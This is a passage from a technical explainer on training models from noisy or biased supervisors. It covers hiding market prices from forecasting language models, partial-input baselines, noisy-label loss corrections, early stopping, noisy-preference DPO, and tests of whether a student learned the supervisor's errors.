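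In this project the labels were outcomes, which contain few errors, so the rule gives no reason to hide the price. Afifi and colleagues hid it because every model that could see it converged on the crowd's estimate. A comparison with visible prices would have measured how well the models copied, and showing the price to only one of two forecasters could reverse their ranking. In training, a model that sees the price can similarly earn a good reward without doing any research. Hiding the price means the model can earn a good reward only through research and what it already knows.

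Training did improve the research. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it went from submitting a forecast on 79% of questions to nearly all of them, with fewer searches. But practice without the price does not teach a model to use one. In one published run, the trained model could have looked up the price and never did. It gave a 20% chance that President Trump would meet Iranian representatives by the end of June 2026, when the crowd's estimate was 11%. (No meeting took place.)

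Other measurements put the cost lower. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a forecasting system with and without the price on 76 questions from betting and forecasting sites:

| Forecaster | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price alone | – | 0.096 |

When shown the price, the model without search did worse than if it had just repeated it. Its gain of 0.013 therefore understates how much the price could have helped, which was at least 0.020. Afifi and colleagues also used questions the crowd had not settled, and their filters left the models less to read, which may explain part of the difference. Alur and colleagues caution that visible prices can hide differences in ability that would matter on subjects where no market exists.

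In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results for 150 open questions every two days, then had language models forecast from the recordings with prices removed. At the last recording before each event, the four models they compared scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and the market scored 0.176. The average of the four was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. The term E[Var(f | R)] describes the same kind of loss. A student with a restricted view can give well-calibrated probabilities and still give the same probability to cases that someone with the full view could tell apart.

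The loss was also uneven. On standard sports bets, which made up more than half the data, the models came within 0.004 of the market. Nearly all the gap came from other subjects. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales forecasts of at most 46,000, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Tao and colleagues attribute such misses to sales figures and dashboards that text searches do not reach. A developer could therefore hide a cue where it adds little and keep it elsewhere, if the supervisor's errors allow it.

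Levy instead used the market price as the training label, in place of the outcome. A price of 0.7 gives the student a probability without the noise of a single outcome, and Levy reports better learning from the prices of heavily traded markets than from outcomes. The price must then be hidden from the student, which could otherwise fit its labels by copying the price, as Burns and colleagues' students did when the prompt included the supervisor's verdict. Even then, the student will learn any error in the price that it can predict from its own evidence.

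### How much a partial input retains

When researchers give a model only part of each example, they usually want to expose flaws in the dataset, but their results also show how much of its performance a model can keep with a restricted view.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used ten datasets in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, but trained a model on the second sentence alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the datasets. The last column shows what share of the possible improvement over always giving the most common answer remains without the first sentence.

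| Dataset | Commonest answer | Second sentence only | Best published result with both | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 | 63% |
| MNLI | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 | 44% |
| SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 | 0% |
| MPE | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 | 0% |

On a fifth dataset, the model given one sentence scored 86.6%, while the best published model given two scored 80.6%. The same kind of restriction can therefore leave a model's performance intact or ruin it, depending on the data.

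High retention can also be an accident of how people made the dataset. For SNLI, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. They often contradicted a caption by writing that somebody was asleep, so a classifier that sees the word "sleeping" can guess the label without the caption. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had language models write the sentences instead. Classifiers that saw only these sentences, without the captions, reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the crowdworkers' sentences. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

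Such cues can lose much of their value on data from another source. The classifier that scored 96% on GPT-4's sentences scored 65% on the crowdworkers', but one trained on the crowdworkers' sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's. Developers measuring how much a restricted view hurts the student's performance should therefore use examples like those the student will be used on, not examples written to fit a label.

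Questions about pictures vary just as much in how well models can answer them without the picture. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models that scored 57% to 94% with the image scored 49% to 60% from the question and answer options alone. GPT-6-Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models that answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image answered only 5% to 9% without it.

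A model given partial input can keep some of its accuracy by inferring what is missing. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on grade-school science, where guessing would give about 25%. The models' written reasoning mentioned several methods, including inferring the missing question. When a model tried this and answered correctly, its inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Such inference reduces the accuracy lost by withholding evidence, but a student that can recover a useful question may also recover a misleading outlet, so a small loss can be a warning of leakage.

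The rest of the input can still be useful when a model scores well on only part of it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) distinguishes between being able to manage without the context and ignoring it when it is there. Testing a cue alone also doesn't show how useful it is, as Feng and colleagues' example of the seemingly useless noun showed. To measure what is lost by hiding evidence, a developer needs to compare a student given the full input with one given the restricted input, scoring both on correct labels.

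### Adding the evidence back at the end

The developer can train the student on the restricted view and add the missing evidence only when someone uses the system. For example, if a forecaster was trained without prices, the developer can still average its forecast with the price afterwards.

Let p be the student's forecast, m the market price and y the outcome, and give the student a weight of w. The Brier score of the blend is

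w² × A + (1 − w)² × B + 2w(1 − w) × C

where A is the student's own Brier score, B is the market's, and C is the average of (p − y)(m − y). C is large when the two miss in the same direction on the same questions. The blend can beat both of its parts only if C is smaller than both A and B.

Alur and colleagues tested blending their system's forecasts with market prices on 1,610 harder questions. The system had a Brier score of 0.126 without the price (lower is better), the market scored 0.111, and a blend with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. These scores imply that C, the average product of the system's and the market's errors, was about 0.096. This is below the market's own score, so adding the system's forecasts improved on the market alone. On 76 easier questions, the blend scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone at 0.075.

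In Tao and colleagues' data, the average of the four models scored 0.219 and the market 0.176. An equal blend of the two scored 0.189, and a blend with a fifth of the weight on the models scored 0.179. The second blend recovered nearly all of what the models had lost by not seeing the price. But C is about 0.18 here, just above the market's own score, so no blend could have beaten it, and a user could have read the price and ignored the models.

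A weak forecaster's mistakes can differ from the market's and still be too large for its forecasts to be useful. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of models' errors and the sizes of the market's, but the model with the lowest correlation did badly on the most uncertain questions.

Another option is to show the model the price when it forecasts. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, puts the price into the prompt as a starting point and reports that this substantially improves forecasts on market questions. The full system did not beat the price by a statistically significant margin on 200 such questions. When Tao and colleagues showed the price to Gemini 3.8 Flash in a trading exercise, the model's disagreement with the market fell by about half. Its score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's.

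The fact-checker's developer can add the outlet back with Bayes' rule. Suppose 60% of true claims but only 40% of false ones come from reputable outlets. A reputable outlet then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an obscure one divides them by 1.5. If the wording implies a 70% chance that a claim is true, the odds are 7 to 3. They become 3.5 to 1, or 78%, for a reputable outlet and about 1.6 to 1, or 61%, for an obscure one.

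The 60% and 40% come from the audit sample, so the checker's excessive trust in reputable outlets doesn't affect the calculation. Estimating these two numbers takes far fewer correct labels than training a student on them would. But the calculation assumes that wording and outlet are independent given the truth. If the student has partly recognised the outlet from its house style, the calculation counts the outlet twice. The developer also has to convert the student's scores into probabilities before doing the calculation.

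### Using the restricted student as a new supervisor

The restricted student can label a large set of claims, and a second student can then be trained on those labels with the full input. The new labels are more accurate than the checker's and no longer favour reputable outlets. The second student might therefore seem able to benefit from both the better labels and the information hidden from the first student.

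The first student's labels depend only on the wording, which the second student also sees as part of the full input, so the second student can predict every label exactly, including the wrong ones. In the earlier example, a claim has a 50% chance of being true judging by its wording alone, but the chance is 60% if it comes from a reputable outlet and 40% if it comes from an obscure one. The first student gives both versions the same score. A second student trained on those scores learns that the outlet makes no difference, so it underrates the claim by 10 points when the outlet is reputable and overrates it by 10 when the outlet is obscure. More training data reinforces these errors.

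If a second student fits the first student's labels perfectly, it can at best match the first. It can improve on the first only where it fails to fit those labels, because of limited capacity, early stopping or what it learned in earlier training. Ordinary weak-to-strong training relies on the same uncertain protections.

The developer can avoid this by training the second student on the first student's labels and showing it only the outlet, not the wording. Co-training exchanges labels between views in the same way. Suppose the first student mislabels 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, whatever the outlet. It will then pass 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 58% of claims from reputable outlets and 42% of claims from obscure ones. Correcting for the two error rates recovers the true rates of 60% and 40%, whereas the checker passed 74% and 34%. The developer can then combine the two views with Bayes'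 rule as before, using the audit sample only to estimate the first student's error rates. But if house style reveals the outlet, the first student will have learned some of the checker's trust in famous names, and the second student will learn it from the first student's labels.

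## Training the student and correcting its scores

Once the evidence is split, the developer trains the student in the ordinary way, fitting it to predict the checker's labels from the student's view of each claim. If the errors are independent and data are unlimited, the student's score for a claim will be 0.3 + 0.5t, where t is the chance that the claim is true. With finite data, a large student can memorise which claims the checker passed and so fit its training labels more closely than this score does.

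### Memorised errors

Nothing in a claim's wording shows that a source was mistaken on the phone. But almost every claim is worded differently, so the student can memorise the checker's verdict on each one, and these verdicts affect how it judges new claims. As a rough model, suppose the student judges a new claim by the most similar claims in its training data, which all have the same correct label, and the checker mislabelled a quarter of them at random. A student that copies the label of the closest claim is wrong 25% of the time. Taking the majority label of the closest 5 lowers this to 10%, and of the closest 25 to about 0.3%. Memorising makes a student behave more like one that copies a single label, while more data gives it more similar claims to average over.

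Networks often learn the general pattern before they memorise wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained simple networks on randomly corrupted labels. With 40% of the labels corrupted, the network still gave the correct answer for 96% of the mislabelled training examples after five passes through the data. Accuracy on new examples peaked between the third and sixth pass, and memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth. After 200 passes, the networks had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels.

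Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the same order in small language models that learned addition from examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000 the models gave the right first digit for nearly all of the corrupted examples, and they began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Even then they got almost all new sums right.

Models do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones, and their accuracy on new problems improved significantly only after they had fitted all the training data. Stopping training early would have prevented these models from learning the task.

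Memorising noisy labels also does less harm in some networks than in others. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, using a training set in which a fifth of the pictures were cars with random labels. Smaller, shallower networks got worse at cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after fitting every random label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that this can happen in a simplified model, but they do not explain how real networks come to behave this way.

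Fine-tuned language models can still suffer badly from random errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped some of the labels on reviews that a model had to judge as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
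| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With unlimited data, none of these flips would lower accuracy. But at a 40% flip rate the slope 1 − a − b is only 0.2, so by the earlier rule the models would need about 25 times as much data. The experiment does not separate the effect of this shortage from that of memorisation, and Llama-2's rise at 30% suggests that results vary considerably between runs. The paper also cites a finding that BERT, an older language model, copes well with artificial random noise but performs much worse when the errors depend on the input.

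### Stopping early and training once

Early stopping ends training before the student memorises much. For one simplified weak-to-strong setting, *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that a student stopped at the right time fits every correctly labelled training example and none of the mislabelled ones. It adds that stopping is not strictly necessary, since a student that fits all the labels may still do well on new examples, though it may also do badly. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) explains that a few passes over the data are often enough for a pretrained model because it starts close to the target and one source of error grows with each pass. But nobody can calculate the best stopping time directly.

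The developer therefore has to decide when to stop training by testing the student on examples outside the training set. If the separation holds and the student cannot predict the checker's errors, the checker's labels for those examples are good enough, because AUC on them rises and falls with the true AUC. If the student can predict the errors, AUC on the checker's labels may keep improving while the student gets worse, so testing on part of the audit sample is safer.

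A student trained for a single pass sees each label only once, so memorising labels does not help it. Developers often set the length of training in steps, so they can easily make more passes than they intend. In *REALM* (2026), the same budget of 12,800 training examples was less than one pass through one dataset and 28 passes through another dataset of only 450 examples. *REALM*'s method learns early in training which annotators are unreliable and gives their labels so little weight that the model never memorises them. The method needs several annotators of different quality, so it would not help with a single fact-checker.

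### Correcting for constant error rates

Neither early stopping nor more data changes the scale of the scores. The simplest correction solves the linear formula for the true chance after training:

t = (score − b)/(1 − a − b)

With a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, a score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.2, and a score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.6. Only a score of 0.6 is left unchanged by the correction. Scores below 0.3 would become negative and scores above 0.8 would exceed 1, so the developer has to set them to 0 and 1 respectively.

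The developer can also build the correction into training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, constructed a loss that equals the loss on correct labels on average. Let ℓ₁ be the penalty for the student's answer if the claim is true and ℓ₀ the penalty if it is false. The corrected penalties are:

claim passed: ((1 − b) × ℓ₁ − a × ℓ₀)/(1 − a − b) = 1.4ℓ₁ − 0.4ℓ₀

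claim rejected: ((1 − a) × ℓ₀ − b × ℓ₁)/(1 − a − b) = 1.6ℓ₀ − 0.6ℓ₁

The checker passes 80% of true claims and rejects the other 20%. The average penalty for a true claim is therefore 0.8 × (1.4ℓ₁ − 0.4ℓ₀) + 0.2 × (1.6ℓ₀ − 0.6ℓ₁) = ℓ₁, the same as if every label were correct. The same calculation for a false claim gives ℓ₀.

The minus signs lead large networks to overfit. As the student becomes certain that a passed claim is true, ℓ₁ falls to zero, but under logistic loss ℓ₀ grows without limit, so the corrected penalty falls without limit. This rewards the student for memorising the checker's verdicts and predicting them with extreme confidence. *SIGUA* (2018) describes this kind of overfitting and modifies the loss to keep it from becoming negative.

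Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a simpler method for developers who need only a yes or no. It multiplies the penalty for contradicting a passed label by 1 − (1 − a + b)/2 = 0.45 and the penalty for contradicting a rejected label by 0.55. This moves the cut-off to the right place without negative terms.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the unbiased loss to more than two classes and compared it with a "forward" correction. Here the student outputs its estimate h of the true chance, and the training software converts it to a prediction of the checker's label before calculating the loss:

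claim passed: −ln(0.3 + 0.5h)

claim rejected: −ln(0.7 − 0.5h)

With enough data, the best h is the true chance. The penalties stay between 0.22 and 1.61, even for a confident answer that contradicts the label. The forward correction did better than the unbiased loss in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. But it does not stop memorisation, because a student still gets the lowest training loss by giving 1 to every passed claim and 0 to every rejected one.

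With a symmetric loss, the error rates don't have to be known if the goal is a good AUC or a low balanced error. A simple symmetric loss for yes/no labels is 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gives to the recorded label. If that probability is 1%, logistic loss pushes the student's underlying score toward the label with a strength of 0.99, while 1 − p pushes it with a strength of about 0.01. Labels that the student confidently contradicts therefore have little effect on training with 1 − p.

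*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) tested the equivalent loss, −p, on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, in one pass through a set of multiple-choice questions. Logistic loss was best with clean labels, while −p was substantially more robust with slightly noisy ones. Both models already answered over 80% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. A student trained with −p that starts with a false belief would also ignore the labels that contradict it.

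### Estimating the error rates

The developer can estimate a and b by counting the checker's misses and false alarms in an audit sample. With 100 audited claims of each kind, the 95% interval for the cut-off, (1 − a + b)/2, runs from about 0.49 to 0.61. The developer could therefore pass claims with a true chance as low as 0.38, or reject others with a true chance of nearly 0.62. Auditing four times as many claims would halve this error.

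The table shows what happens when the estimates are wrong. The true rates are those in the first row.

| Estimated a | Estimated b | Cut-off | True chance at that cut-off | A score of 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In the last row, both estimates are too high by the same amount, which leaves the cut-off in place but distorts the probabilities.

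Patrini and colleagues estimate the rates without any correct labels, by using examples that are almost certainly true or almost certainly false. A claim that is certainly false has a score of b, and one that is certainly true has a score of 1 − a, so the developer can get both rates from the lowest and highest scores. This works only if such examples exist and the student predicts the checker's labels accurately. If the wording never implies a chance of truth above 90% or below 10%, the highest score is 0.75 and the lowest is 0.35. The developer would then estimate a at 0.25 and b at 0.35, and the correction would turn a 90% chance into certainty. Memorisation is worse, because a student that has memorised its labels gives scores near 0 and 1, which makes the checker look almost perfect. In Patrini and colleagues' experiments, estimating the rates was the main obstacle to near-perfect results.

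A developer can also write obviously true and obviously false claims and send them to the checker. If the checker makes fewer mistakes on these than on ordinary claims, both estimates of its error rates will be too low.

The developer doesn't need any of this if they only need to rank claims, for example to decide which ones an editor should look at first. They do need a probability if they want to combine the score with information about the outlet using Bayes' rule, or to act only on claims that are at least 95% likely to be true.

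### Preferences between replies

Chatbot developers often train on comparisons, in which a person or a model picks the better of two replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these comparisons to make a language model more likely to write the preferred kind of reply. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapts the unbiased loss to DPO, assuming that every comparison has the same probability ε of being reversed. Its bound on the model's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). When ε is 30%, the factor is 2.5, and offsetting it takes about six times as many comparisons.

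Ranking can be enough here too. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward that ranks replies correctly is enough to improve the model. It also shows that separate error rates for the two positions in a pair reduce to a single rate, because swapping the replies swaps the label. Its example is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's replies to GPT-3's. But a single rate describes that annotator properly only if the student cannot recognise GPT-4's style, because a student that can recognise it will learn the same preference.

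A constant error rate is implausible for comparisons, since people make more mistakes when two replies are nearly equal in quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates errors of this kind as a more realistic alternative to uniform noise. Such errors do little damage as long as the annotator would pick the better reply more than half the time in every pair. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels drawn from a model with this error pattern differed from the noiseless labels in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. Learning still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

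Errors that favour one kind of reply are more serious. Suppose an annotator picks the better reply 90% of the time when it is longer but only 40% of the time when it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, the average reversal rate is 35%. A student that sees the lengths learns to prefer the worse reply whenever the better one is shorter. Correcting with the average rate makes this worse, because it lowers the student's score for the shorter, better reply from 0.40 to (0.40 − 0.35)/0.30 = 0.17. The developer can avoid the problem by asking only about replies of similar length.

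*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the reversal rate vary with the length of the replies, how predictable their text is, and how strongly the model prefers one of them. This can represent an annotator who gets tired of long texts but not one who favours the longer reply, because the length features are the average length and the size of the difference in length, which stay the same whichever reply is longer.

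Other methods try to identify which comparisons were reversed. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how accurately this can be done when each pair has only one annotation. If the better reply would normally win 90% of the time, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even the best possible detector is wrong in 10% of cases. Their method reduces the weight of labels that the model contradicts and reverses those it contradicts most strongly. When they artificially reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, the fine-tuned model's results did not get worse as the share rose. But their guarantee requires the first version of the model to be roughly right. A model that had already learned to prefer long replies would treat correct labels as mistakes.

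### Graded scores

Comparisons can also come from graded scores. Suppose the checker scores articles from 0 to 100 with a random error of typically 10 points. It will then put two articles in the wrong order 36% of the time if their true scores differ by 5 points, but only 2% of the time if they differ by 30. The chance of a reversal therefore varies between pairs even when every score has the same typical error. *DrEM* (2026) estimates this chance for every pair of videos in a recommendation system, and proves that its correction works better the closer the estimate is to the real value.

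Training on the grades directly has another weakness, which yes/no labels do not share. The student can rank articles in the wrong order even when the checker's errors are independent of the text given the truth. Suppose the checker gives each article the grade it deserves, but never more than 80. One article certainly deserves 75. Another, judging by its text, is equally likely to deserve 60 or 100, so its average is 80. The student learns to predict 75 for the first and (60 + 80)/2 = 70 for the second, which reverses their order.

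If there are only a few grades, the developer can treat them as classes and use Patrini and colleagues' corrections with a table of how often the checker mistakes each grade for each of the others. Five grades require 20 error rates, so the audit must be much larger than for a yes/no label.

### Measuring what the student learned

The developer should test the student on audited claims that were not used to train it or to choose the cut-off and stopping time. A useful comparison is a second student of the same size, trained in the same way on the same labels, but with access to the withheld evidence.

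Suppose half of all claims have a 70% chance of being true and half have a 30% chance, regardless of outlet. Both students fit the labels perfectly and use a cut-off of 0.5:

| | Student that sees the outlet | Student that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the checker's labels | 66% | 60% |
| AUC on the checker's labels | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on the truth | 60% | 70% |
| AUC on the truth | 0.60 | 0.70 |

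A developer who tested the students on the checker's labels would choose the wrong one. AUC on noisy labels ranks students correctly only if the label errors are independent of the students' inputs. Here the errors depend on the outlet, which one of the students is given.

The two students differ on a quarter of claims, and the one without the outlet is right on 70% of those. An audit of about 190 random claims would have an 80% chance of detecting that it is more accurate, at the 5% significance level. The developer can get the same chance with about 47 claims by auditing only those on which the students disagree, since the rest don't affect the comparison. However, this smaller audit doesn't measure how accurate either student is overall.

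If both students predict the truth equally well, the checker's errors may not depend on the outlet, or seeing the outlet may have helped the unrestricted student as much as it hurt. The restricted student may also have inferred the outlet from the text, in which case it will predict the checker's labels about as well as the other student does.

Li and Cai point out that a student can beat the labels it learned from, beat the best single supervisor or match a student trained on correct labels, and that none of these results implies another. The developer should also train a student on the audit labels alone. If that student does as well as the one trained with the checker's labels, those labels have added nothing.

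Several signs suggest that the student has learned to predict the supervisor instead of the truth:

- It repeats the supervisor's mistakes. In the example above, the student that sees the outlet passes 88% of the false claims that the checker passed, but only 55% of those that the checker rejected. The restricted student passes 30% of both.
- During training, it gets better at predicting the supervisor's labels on new examples while its accuracy on audited ones falls. If it were only memorising noise, both would usually get worse.
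- A larger student, or more of the supervisor's labels, gives lower accuracy on audited examples.
- The supervisor's labels fall outside the range that constant error rates allow. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the checker should pass between 30% and 80% of any group of claims that the student can pick out. If it passes only 16% of the new claims to which the student gives its lowest scores, the student has found something that predicts the checker's errors.
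- Rewriting a claim in the style of a reputable outlet raises its score, even though it asserts the same thing.
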